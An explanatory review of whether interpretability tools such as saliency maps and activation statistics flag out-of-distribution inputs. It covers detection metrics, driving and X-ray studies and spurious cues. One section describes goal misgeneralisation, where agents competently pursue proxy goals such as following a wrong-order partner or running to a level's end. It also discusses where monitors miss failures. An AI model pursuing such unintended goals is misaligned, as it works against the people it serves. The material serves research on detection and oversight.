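# Do interpretability tools register that a model has left its training distribution?

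## What does it mean to leave the training distribution, and what would count as noticing?

A machine-learning model is trained on a finite set of examples and then used on new inputs. Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data the model receives in use. Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are called in-distribution, and all others are out-of-distribution, or OOD. Accuracy tends to fall on OOD inputs, and there is often no outward sign of the drop because a neural network can be as confident in a wrong answer as in a right one.

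Interpretability tools examine what happens inside trained networks. Some read activations, the numbers a network computes at an internal layer while processing an input. Others estimate which parts of the input influenced the output. If these measurements change when a model receives an input unlike its training data, they could serve as a warning, perhaps an earlier or more reliable one than anything visible in the model's answers. Whether they do depends largely on what the warning is meant to detect.

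### Two kinds of shift

The data for a classification task come from a joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2021) classifies shifts by which part of that distribution changes. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different, so $P(X)$ changes, but the set of possible labels stays the same. In a semantic shift, new categories appear, which changes $P(Y)$ and also $P(X)$, because inputs from new categories look different too.

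For a classifier trained to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, cartoon cats are a covariate shift, because the drawings look little like photographs but "cat" is still the right answer. An airplane, an example from *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), is a semantic shift, because the model has no right answer available. The same distinction applies to text. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) gives the example of a sentiment classifier that moves from film reviews to book reviews, where "book" replaces "movie" but "beautifully" still signals praise. Its example of a semantic shift is a flight-booking assistant that receives a request for meal vouchers.

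A good model should label the cartoon cat correctly and decline to label the airplane. Designers build image networks so that changes in appearance alone don't alter the prediction, and Li and colleagues observe that this makes covariate shift harder to detect from those predictions.

Where the training distribution ends is also partly a matter of choice. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened test images in steps from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their network labelled 93.7% of the original images correctly, then 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the brightness factor rose to 2, 3 and 4. The data don't determine at which step the images became OOD. Strictly, they argue, only the training examples are indisputably in-distribution, and every benchmark in this field depends on someone's decision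 about where the distribution ends.

### Why the line is harder to draw for a language model

One can at least inspect the training set of an image classifier. A large language model learns from much of the public internet, its developer often does not disclose the data, and the training happens in several stages. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, therefore define out-of-distribution (OOD) separately for each stage, such as pretraining or the later stage in which the model learns to follow instructions. A coding request in an odd format may be ordinary relative to the pretraining text but unlike the instruction data. If the model then fails, it fails at following the instruction, and more knowledge of code would not help.

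Inputs that look new often have close equivalents in the training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data. They looked for semantic duplicates, meaning training items that pose the same task as a test question in different words, or that supply the idea needed to solve it. Although they searched all the post-training data but only a 1% sample of the pretraining data, they found a duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for about 76% of the problems in a set from the programming-contest site CodeForces. All the standard filters they tried, combined, removed only 10.87% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.57% of the MBPP ones. If an experimenter gives a language model supposedly unseen problems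 and finds no novelty signal, the problems may have been familiar to the model.

Models that hold conversations or act over many steps also partly determine their own later inputs, so the distribution shifts as they work. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a language model can face a shift in goals, in the form of the interaction or in unstated assumptions while the text itself looks ordinary. A claim that a language model has "left its training distribution" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the training stage, the sample of data and the respect in which the new inputs differ.

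### Unfamiliar inputs, coming errors and wrong goals

When a monitor raises an alarm, it may have detected that the input is unfamiliar, that the model is about to make an error, or that the model is pursuing the wrong goal. Much of the literature does not clearly separate these conditions, though each can occur without the others.

Guérin and colleagues give the cleanest separation of novelty from error. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which its output matches the truth,

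$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

where $f$ is the model and $\Omega(x)$ the correct answer for input $x$. The scope belongs to a particular model. Train a different network on the same data and the scope changes, while the training distribution stays where it was. A monitor for errors should reject whatever falls outside the scope. A monitor for novelty should reject whatever falls outside the training distribution, and it earns full marks even when it waves through a familiar input that the model gets wrong.

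A model can handle unusual inputs well. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* tests a sentiment classifier trained on short film reviews, which scored 93.8% on held-out film reviews and 94.4% on Yelp reviews of businesses. A separate language model trained on the film reviews assigned lower probabilities to the Yelp text, and a detector based on those probabilities told the two sources apart almost perfectly, with an AUROC (defined below) of 0.987, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier's own confidence scored only 0.575, which makes it nearly useless as a novelty detector, but lower confidence on the Yelp reviews would have been unwarranted because the classifier was right just as often.

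Models often make mistakes on familiar inputs. The CIFAR-10 network above mislabelled about 6% of unmodified test images. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials; the correct answer is 1. Outsiders can't check whether that exact question was in the training data, but a short English question about spelling is not unusual. They also prove that a model would still make errors if its training data had none, because some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. A novelty detector would do little to catch these errors, because a birthday question looks like every other birthday question.

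The wrong goal is the least intuitive of the three. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, which changed from one episode to the next. During training, an expert bot always visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that took a wrong order. The agent followed it, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before, and kept collecting penalties even though it could observe them. Its perception and movement still worked, but it was using them to do something nobody wanted.

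### Goal misgeneralisation

Goal misgeneralisation is the competent pursuit, in a new setting, of a goal that matched the intended one only during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, for agents that learn from rewards. Such an agent learns to maximise a reward $R$, the intended objective. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if, in a changed environment, the agent earns little of $R$ because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward $R'$, the behavioural objective.

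It is hard to establish that a policy "appears to optimise" a reward, since almost any behaviour is optimal for some contrived reward. Langosco and colleagues therefore compare two explanations of what the agent did. The first is a mixture of goal-directed agents, each pursuing some reward, and the second is a mixture of "devices", policies that act without optimising anything. They count the policy as having misgeneralised its goal if the agent gets low reward and its path through the new environment is on average more probable under the first mixture.

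A shift can instead cause a failure of capability. When Shah and colleagues turned the sphere agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This failure is milder, since an agent that stands still or wanders at random usually ends up with a reward of 0 or 1, while the one that followed the anti-expert scored well below zero. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization is wider than that of Langosco and colleagues, since it covers any learning system. It is also stricter in one respect, because the model must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, in the sense that a little tuning would get it to do the task. Without that condition, an agent that could no longer do the intended task at all might count as having the wrong goal.

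Their text example shows how small the new element can be. They prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, with ten dialogues in which the model evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3 after asking the user for the two unknown values. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?", received the reply 6, and correctly answered 8. This behaviour fits the goal of asking at least one question before answering, which agreed with the intended goal on every example in the prompt.

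This agreement makes the problem possible. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls it goal-environment ambiguity. The training situations fit two goals equally well, so training may produce a model with either. The unintended one is called the proxy goal. In the best-known experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent in the video game CoinRun learned to run to the right-hand end of the level, where the coin had always been. Until somebody moves the coin, such an agent sees familiar inputs and makes no errors, so a novelty detector and an error detector would both find nothing, even though whatever flaw the agent has is already present.

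Behaviour also does not necessarily become erratic when the setting changes. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach particular coloured shapes in small mazes, then gave each agent a choice between two objects, for all 276 possible pairs. Training had not dictated those choices, yet a single score per object for each agent correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of held-out pairs. The agents had orderly preferences well outside their training, though these were toy mazes and larger systems may differ.

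These definitions cover only behaviour, and Shah and colleagues state that a model can meet theirs without any internal representation of a goal. If the sphere agent follows its partner through a large set of habits rather than a represented goal, then searching its activations for a goal may turn up nothing. Whether a model represents its goal is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies from model to model.

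### The tools, and what each takes in

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) reduces noticing to comparing a score $s(x,f)$, computed from an input $x$ and a model $f$, with a threshold $\lambda$. The detector flags the input as out-of-distribution (OOD) only if the score is at or above the threshold, which requires no awareness. A score that rises as inputs become less like the training data is a novelty score. The tools differ in where the score comes from.

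A saliency map, or feature attribution, gives each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, a number that estimates how much that part influenced one of the model's outputs. People usually view these numbers as a heat map, so a detector needs an additional step that reduces them to a single score.

Activation statistics take in the activations at one or more layers and compare them with a stored summary of the activations that the training data produced. The output is a novelty score. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation $h$ lies from the nearest class average $\mu_c$, and counts a deviation for more in directions where the training data hardly vary:

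$$s(x) = \min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu_c),$$

with $\Sigma$ the covariance of the training activations.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that keeps only the $k$ strongest directions. The SAE produces a short list of active features, many of which match a concept that a person can name, and a reconstruction error, which is the part of the activation that the sum fails to reproduce. Either can be used to compute a novelty score.

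A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes an activation and outputs the probability of some property, such as "this statement is false". Training one requires labelled examples of the property. With the right examples, a probe can target novelty, error or, in principle, a goal, but a probe for unfamiliar inputs needs examples of such inputs in advance.

Behavioural detectors use only a model's inputs and outputs, including its output probabilities and any text it writes. The classic one, from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), treats a low probability on a classifier's top answer as a warning. These detectors are the standard of comparison because they need little computation and no access to the model's internals.

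An internal tool might catch failures that checks on a network's input and output would miss. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) makes this case for a network that helps to land aircraft. A camera image may look valid and the network's output may be numerically confident even though the internal features needed for a sound prediction are absent. But activations may also fail to reveal an unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues give the example of a network trained only to separate cats from dogs. Training did not require it to learn what distinguishes airplanes from both, so its activations for an airplane may resemble those for a cat. They argue that neither an activation far from the training data nor uncertainty between cat and dog is the same thing as an input from outside the training distribution.

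### Scoring a detector

Most studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positive cases caught (the true-positive rate) against the share of negative cases wrongly flagged (the false-positive rate) as the detector's threshold moves from strict to lax. The area is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, though many papers report percentages instead.

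FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts as in-distribution when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. Lower is better. The name is confusing because the "positives" are the in-distribution inputs, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts. Some papers reverse the measure and report the share of in-distribution inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs.

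A monitor can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the thresholds people would use. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes a monitor for language-model agents that combined activations with observable signals. In one test, it reached an AUROC of 0.957, but at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught 64% of the cases it was built to catch, against a target of 80%.

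The rarity of the thing sought is a bigger problem. Imagine that a model receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 1,000 are novel, and that a detector catches 80% of the novel ones with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It raises 800 true alarms. It also flags 5% of the 999,000 familiar inputs, which makes 49,950 false ones. Of 50,750 alarms in all, fewer than 2% are right. The general formula for this share, called precision, is

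$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + a(1-\pi)},$$

where $r$ is the share of novel inputs caught, $a$ the false-alarm rate and $\pi$ the proportion of novel inputs. For half the alarms in the example to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.08%.

AUROC does not change with $\pi$, so it can look excellent at any value of $\pi$. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) calculates precision for a detector that catches 63.2% of AI agent failures at a 10% false-alarm rate. In the test runs, 87% of attempts were failures, and precision was 0.97 or above. It would fall to 0.25 if 5% of attempts were failures, and to 0.06 if 1% were.

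How much this matters depends on what an alarm triggers. The imagined detector is a useful first filter if a slower and better check follows, because it reduces a million inputs to about 51,000, among which novel inputs are about 16 times as common. If each alarm stops the system or summons a person, people will soon turn the detector off. So far, an alarm has also counted as correct whenever the input is novel, but a model can handle novel inputs correctly, as the film-review classifier did with most of its Yelp reviews. If the model correctly handles half of the novel inputs the detector flags, only 400 of the 50,750 alarms mark an input that is both novel and about to be mishandled.

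## Do saliency maps change on unfamiliar inputs?

If a network recognises dogs mainly by their faces, its saliency map for an animal it was never trained on might look scattered or misplaced, and a person or a program could treat that as a warning. People looking at the maps have mostly missed such problems, but programs that compute statistics from the same kind of gradients have often caught them. The main experiments, from 2019 to 2024, mostly used convolutional image networks, so their results may not apply to current language models.

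### How to compute a map

The simplest map uses the gradient of the model's output. Let $S_c(x)$ be the score that a classifier gives to class $c$ for an image $x$. Each pixel's value in the map is the size of the score's derivative with respect to that pixel:

$$M(x) = \left|\nabla_x S_c(x)\right|.$$

If raising one pixel's brightness by 0.01 raises the score for "dog" by 0.02, that pixel gets a value of about 2. Gradients can fluctuate sharply between nearly identical images, so a variant called SmoothGrad adds random noise to each of several copies of the image and averages the resulting maps. Another variant, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline image, often a blank one, to the real image.

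Grad-CAM works at an internal layer. A convolutional network splits its processing into channels, and each channel holds a grid of activations that respond to some pattern at each location. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$ on a grid of width $W$ and height $H$. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each channel's grid, which estimates how strongly the channel affects the class score. It then adds up the channels, using those averages as weights:

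$$w_k = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so the map keeps only regions that count in favour of the class. Software then stretches this coarse grid over the image as a heat map.

### What a viewer sees

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested whether saliency maps look different when a network is outside its domain. They used four networks to compute maps for images from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. One network was trained on Fashion-MNIST, and the other three were trained respectively on handwritten digits, photographs of birds and dogs, and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For 190 images and 15 saliency methods, they compared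 the clothing network's map with each other network's map of the same image.

They measured agreement in two ways. Structural similarity estimates how alike two pictures look, and equals 1 if they are identical. Rank correlation compares how two maps rank pixels by importance, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. For plain gradients, the digit network's maps had an average structural similarity of 0.70 to the clothing network's maps, but a rank correlation of 0.0013. The maps look fairly alike, but their pixel rankings are almost unrelated. The bird-and-dog network gave nearly the same figures (0.70 and 0.0012). The ImageNet network's maps had a somewhat lower structural similarity, 0.57, although the paper's text singles that network out as an example of visual similarity.

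Some saliency methods are especially unlikely to reveal that an input is unfamiliar. In a separate test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of a trained ImageNet network with random ones, starting at the top layer and working down. Maps from guided backpropagation, which alters how gradients pass backwards through the network, hardly changed when the upper layers had random weights. Several related methods behaved the same way. A map that doesn't depend on what the upper layers learned can't show that an input is unlike anything those layers were trained on.

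Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs, the model's predicted breeds and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. In one condition, the dogs belonged to breeds that the model had never learned. Participants declined to recommend the model because the predicted labels were wrong, and the maps played little part in their decision. Judging a model by its labels works only for someone who already knows the right answer. The researchers acknowledge that people might rely more on the maps in a task where they have no expertise.

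The Fashion-MNIST experiment kept the image fixed and changed the network, so it doesn't quite match a monitor's situation. A monitor has one network and a stream of familiar and unfamiliar images, with no map from a better-suited network for comparison. The near-zero rank correlation is also hard to interpret, because two networks trained separately on Fashion-MNIST might rank pixels differently too. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from unfamiliarity. The experiment does support a warning that a map can look reasonable on visual inspection even when the network was never trained on anything like the image.

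### Counting gradients instead of looking at them

Chen and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, made the comparison that a monitor needs, with familiar and unfamiliar images passing through the same network. They also did without a human viewer. They had noticed that many gradients inside the network are exactly zero when the image is familiar, and that far fewer are zero when it is not. For channel $k$ of layer $l$, one version of their method computes the share of positions with a non-zero gradient:

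$$\epsilon_{kl} = \frac{1}{WH}\left|\left\{(i,j) : \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^{kl}_{ij}} \neq 0\right\}\right|.$$

The novelty score combines these shares across layers and channels as $\sqrt{\sum_{k,l}\epsilon_{kl}^2}$. Computing it requires neither training data nor examples of unfamiliar inputs.

*GAIA* attributes the pattern to uncertainty. When a network recognises an object, most features are irrelevant to its answer, whereas for an unknown object it assigns some importance to almost every feature. The paper proves that a feature whose gradient is always zero has zero importance, but it relies on observation for the claim that unfamiliar images produce fewer zeros.

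The count worked well on small images. With ResNet34, a standard network, trained on CIFAR-10, it misclassified 3.26% of unfamiliar images as familiar at the usual threshold (FPR95), averaged over five outside collections. The rate was 26.36% for the best earlier method in the comparison and 28.96% for the Mahalanobis distance on activations. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the rate was 29.10% for the count and 74.51% for the best earlier method. *GAIA* reports the reductions from the best earlier method as 23.10% and 45.41%, which are differences in percentage points.

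The advantage was less consistent in other tests. With a different network trained on CIFAR-100, the count wrongly accepted 87% of unfamiliar images from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs of objects, while a simple check of the classifier's top probability accepted 77%. In tests on full-sized ImageNet photographs, a second version of the method, based on channel-average gradients like those in Grad-CAM, did better than the count, accepting 37.42% of unfamiliar images. ASH, a method that trims activations, accepted only 32.18%, though Chen and colleagues object that it requires careful tuning. They also report poorer results on vision transformers, which process images with the same kind of network used in language models.

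A viewer could easily miss this signal because drawing a heat map discards most of it. Grad-CAM averages the gradients within each channel, adds the channels together and sets negative totals to zero, which makes it impossible to recover how many of the original gradients were zero. The signal is also weak near the pixels, where a plain gradient map gets its values. When *GAIA* used only the first of ResNet34's four blocks of layers on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.99 for the last block. The count also combines a very large number of small differences, most of which would mean nothing to a person looking at them individually.

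All of these tests concern semantic shift, since the unfamiliar images belong to categories outside the training labels. A high score therefore indicates a new category, but it doesn't establish that the network would mishandle a familiar category in an unfamiliar style, such as a cartoon cat.

### Warnings for a self-driving car

A statistic computed from saliency maps can also predict errors, at least in a simulator. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) monitored DAVE-2, an Nvidia network that takes a camera image and outputs a steering angle. The tool computes a SmoothGrad map for each image. The paper calls these "attention maps", but they are gradients of the steering angle and are unrelated to the attention layers of a language model.

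ThirdEye reduces the maps to a single number, which can be the average intensity of a map, the average change from one map to the next, or the error an autoencoder makes in reproducing a map. The autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and restore it, was trained only on maps of normal driving, so it should reproduce unusual maps badly. The researchers used sunny laps to set an alarm threshold that should give false alarms about 5% of the time in normal conditions.

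Tests of ThirdEye covered 51 laps in unfamiliar weather or light and 20 sunny laps with deliberately flawed versions of the driving network, called mutants, some of which had been trained on wrongly labelled data. The car failed 349 times, and about two-thirds of the failures came from the mutants. When ThirdEye used the change between maps as its score, it raised an alarm before 99% of the failures, averaged over lead times of one, two and three seconds. It caught 98% at three seconds, which earlier work in the same simulator had found sufficient to avoid a failure at the car's speed of 30 miles per hour. But only 44% of the alarms were correct. SelfOracle, an older tool that runs an autoencoder on the camera images and doesn't use the driving network, caught 86% of the failures, and 31% of its alarms were correct.

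Two of the same researchers later took part in a comparison that was much less favourable to saliency maps. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) tested deep ensembles, each made of several copies of the driving network trained from different random starting points. The ensemble raises an alarm if the copies disagree about the steering angle. The table gives precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and recall (the share of failures caught), averaged over the three lead times and the different kinds of test.

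| Detector | Source of its score | Stocco and colleagues, 2022: precision / recall | Grewal and colleagues, 2024: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | Saliency maps | 44% / 99% | 24% / 88% |
| SelfOracle | Camera images | 31% / 86% | 60% / 79% |
| Ensemble of 5 | Steering angles | not tested | 78% / 94% |
| Ensemble of 50 | Steering angles | not tested | 96% / 94% |

The ensemble of 50 caught every failure one second ahead, with no false alarms. Three seconds ahead, it caught 84%, and 89% of its alarms were correct. Computing a ThirdEye map for every image also took about 105 times as long as running an ensemble. Grewal and colleagues describe ensembles as a white-box method, meaning one with access to the network's internals, but the score itself needs only the steering angles. An ensemble does require training and running several networks instead of one.

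SelfOracle outperformed ThirdEye in 2024, reversing the 2022 ranking, although the tests came from the same collection of simulations. Grewal and colleagues changed the length of the time windows to match each simulation's real frame rate and chose the best threshold separately for each tool. They also counted 265 failures instead of 349. If such choices can reverse the order of two detectors, a modest advantage in a single study isn't strong evidence that either is better.

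The averages also obscure a difference between unfamiliar conditions and faulty networks. In the 2024 tests with extreme weather and light, SelfOracle and ThirdEye caught nearly the same share of failures (95% and 94%), but 72% of SelfOracle's alarms were correct, compared with only 19% of ThirdEye's. On the mutants, which drove in familiar sunshine, ThirdEye caught 95% of the failures and SelfOracle 57%. This is roughly what we would expect if camera images reveal strange weather and gradients reveal a faulty network. However, the alarm thresholds came from laps by the original network, so a mutant's maps might exceed them just because the network was different, even when the car wasn't about to leave the road.

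### Explanation shift

Many deployed models work on tables of data, such as loan applications or survey answers. For these models, the question is often whether a whole batch of new records differs from the old ones. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) compares the model's feature attributions rather than the records themselves, since some differences between the records may not affect the model.

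They use Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input features. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to the prediction across all combinations of the other features. For a linear model with independent features, this reduces to

$$\phi_j(x) = a_j\,(x_j - \mu_j),$$

where $a_j$ is the model's coefficient for feature $j$ and $\mu_j$ the feature's average. The Shapley values for an input always add up to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction. If two inputs receive different predictions, then at least one of their Shapley values must differ too. But the values can change while the total stays the same, so they can contain information that the predictions lack.

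The detector computes Shapley values for held-out records from the original data and for the new records, then trains a second classifier to tell the two sets of values apart. If this classifier does no better than guessing, with an AUROC near 0.5, the model is using its features the same way as before.

In one synthetic test, a model learned to predict the product of two features. Mougan and colleagues then introduced a correlation of 0.2 between the features without changing the distribution of either one. Tests on each feature separately found no change, but tests on their Shapley values found overwhelming evidence of one. This comparison slightly overstates the method's advantage, since a classifier that looks at both features together can also find the change. The advantage was clearer when they shifted a third feature that didn't affect the answer. The inputs changed, but the Shapley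 values and predictions did not, so the detector correctly raised no alarm.

Another of their examples shows that explanations can shift without the model making an error. A model adds two features, one ranging from 0 to 1 and the other from 1 to 2. In the new data, the ranges swap. Each feature's contributions change, but the distribution of predictions stays the same. The explanation detector raises an alarm even though every prediction is still correct.

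For a more realistic test, Mougan and colleagues trained a model on 2014 survey data from California to predict whether a person's journey to work took more than 20 minutes, then applied it to survey data from 2018. California's 2018 data differed least from the training data, and Puerto Rico's differed most, mainly because of citizenship status. The method can identify the feature responsible, which makes it more useful than a novelty score alone. But it can't detect a change in the relationship between features and correct answers, or predict how much accuracy will fall. The researchers left images and text for later work.

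### Good maps and good generalisation

Doctors and engineers sometimes use saliency maps more informally. If a map shows a chest X-ray network attending to the lungs, they take this as a sign that the network will work at another hospital, and if it shows the network attending to the patient's shoulder, they distrust the network. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) started with this assumption in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* and found evidence against it.

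They built training sets in which a disease was correlated with an irrelevant feature. For enlarged hearts, 90% of the sick patients' X-rays in the training data came from one source, and the test data reversed this pattern. For pneumonia, they did the same with the direction from which the image was taken. They then trained networks with several methods meant to stop the networks from using anything outside a medically relevant region. To judge the maps, they measured the overlap between the most important pixels and that region on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

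On the pneumonia task, an ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.20 on the test data, worse than guessing, because the irrelevant pattern was now associated with the opposite label. Its saliency maps had an overlap of 0.10. One method penalised the network if scrambling the pixels outside the region changed its activations. This raised the AUROC to 0.68, but the overlap fell slightly to 0.08. Another method, which penalised gradients outside the region, had the highest overlap, 0.17, but its AUROC was 0.49, no better than guessing.

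Results on the heart task were also mixed. Training on images with scrambled surroundings raised the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.77 but lowered the overlap from 0.40 to 0.38. Penalising changes in activations improved both, raising the AUROC to 0.73 and the overlap to 0.62. However, in an artificial task where networks had to count crosses and ignore a box in the corner, good maps were associated with good generalisation.

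The difference probably arises because a map shows where a network found its evidence but not what that evidence was. In the artificial task, the misleading box was in its own corner. In an X-ray, the traces of a particular machine or hospital can run through the lungs themselves, so a network can focus on the lungs and still rely on those traces. Viviano and colleagues caution that they used small medical data sets with large shifts, so the link might be stronger elsewhere. For X-rays of this kind, though, a sensible-looking map is poor evidence that a network will work well at a new hospital.

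### Cues that nobody knew to look for

The irrelevant patterns in those X-rays are spurious cues, features that go with the right answer in the training data but have no real connection to it. Like proxy goals, they stay hidden until the model meets inputs where the cue no longer predicts the right answer. Ideally, researchers would find the cue before that happens, without knowing in advance what it is.

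Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted cues in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The cues were a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background, each tied to one class. They counted a network as reliant on a cue only if adding it to other images switched the prediction to the cue's class more than 85% of the time.

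When the researchers knew the cue and supplied images that contained it, saliency maps usually highlighted visible cues but did poorly on the blur. They also tended to highlight the tag in networks that ignored it, so even a tester who suspected the right cue could draw the wrong conclusion.

To represent a tester who doesn't know about the cue, the researchers computed maps for images without it and compared the maps from networks that relied on the cue with those from clean networks. In the hand X-rays with the hospital tag, the structural similarity between the two sets of maps was 0.75 for guided backpropagation and between 0.35 and 0.39 for the other three methods. The researchers conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown cue. The score for guided backpropagation supports this, but they class scores from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so most of the maps from flawed networks did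 differ from those of clean networks. However, a tester has only one of the two maps and can't see the difference.

A study with 200 people largely supports the pessimistic view. Participants rated whether they would recommend a model, again from 1 to 5. Among those given no hint about the cue, the median rating for a flawed model was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. A normal model received a median of 4 either way. The maps may have made people somewhat more doubtful, but not enough to reject the flawed model. Among participants told about possible cues, the flawed model's median with SmoothGrad was also 3.

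Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied directly in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replacing the human tester with a classifier. For each of three cues, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. The classifier learned from the heat maps of 70 networks of each kind, then judged from single heat maps of the remaining 60 networks whether the network relied on the cue. Guessing would be right half the time. The classifier was right for 72% to 83% of the maps with simple two-dimensional shapes, depending on the cue, and for 99% to 100% with images of three-dimensional shapes.

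The hardest images contained no cue and belonged to a class unrelated to it. Accuracy on these fell to between 59% and 69% for the two-dimensional shapes but stayed above 98% for the three-dimensional ones. Cardozo and colleagues see nothing obvious in such maps that would alert a person. Relying on a cue apparently changes how a network processes even unrelated images, and its gradients reflect that change.

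The two results are compatible, because a heat map can contain information that a person can't extract. But the classifier was trained on 70 networks already known to have exactly the flaw in question, on toy images and with a clean set for contrast, so the cue was not really unknown in its case. An ordinary tester, with a single network and no examples of its flaw, could not train such a classifier.

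## Do activation statistics separate the familiar from the unfamiliar?

An activation statistic requires only one trained network and a sample of its training data, not a collection of flawed networks to learn from. On image benchmarks, novelty scores computed from activations often detect unfamiliar inputs well, although the best score for one network can be the worst for another. In language models, such scores have separated normal from abnormal behaviour almost perfectly on some tasks and done no better than guessing on others.

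### Distances and energy

Most detectors use the layer just before the output, which represents an image as a single list of numbers, $h$. The list has 768 entries in ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, and 2,048 in ResNet-50, a convolutional network.

To compute a Mahalanobis distance, the detector first averages the training activations of each class $c$, which gives the class a centre $\mu_c$. It then measures how the $N$ training activations scatter around their own centres:

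$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(h_i-\mu_{y_i})(h_i-\mu_{y_i})^{\top},$$

where $y_i$ is the class of training image $i$. The novelty score is the squared distance to the nearest centre, measured relative to this scatter. Suppose the training activations have a variance of 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another, with no correlation between the two. An activation that lies 2 units from the centre in both directions scores $2^2/4 = 1$ for the first and $2^2/0.25 = 16$ for the second. The same displacement counts sixteen times as much where the training data vary less.

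This method treats every class as a cloud of the same elliptical shape. Nearest-neighbour distance makes no such assumption. *Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification with Feature Fusion and Vision Transformer* (2026), which uses it to recognise radio transmitters, describes the procedure: compute the distance from the new input's features to those of every training sample, then select the $K$ closest. A common way to get a novelty score is to scale all activations to length one and take the distance to the $k$-th closest,

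$$s(x) = \left\lVert \frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert} - u_{(k)} \right\rVert,$$

where $u_{(k)}$ is that neighbour's scaled activation. Using the $k$-th neighbour instead of the first stops a single odd training image from making a strange input look familiar. The drawback is storage, because the detector has to keep and search a large set of training activations, while the Mahalanobis detector keeps only the class centres and one matrix.

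The energy score doesn't compare activations at all. It uses the logits, the raw class scores $z_c = w_c^{\top}h + b_c$ that the network converts into probabilities:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_c e^{z_c}.$$

An input with higher energy counts as more novel. For a network with two classes, logits of 2 and 0 give the top class a probability of 88%, and so do logits of 12 and 10, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The energies are −2.1 and −12.1. The energy score therefore reflects the overall size of the logits, which the probabilities don't, so it can't be computed from the probabilities alone.

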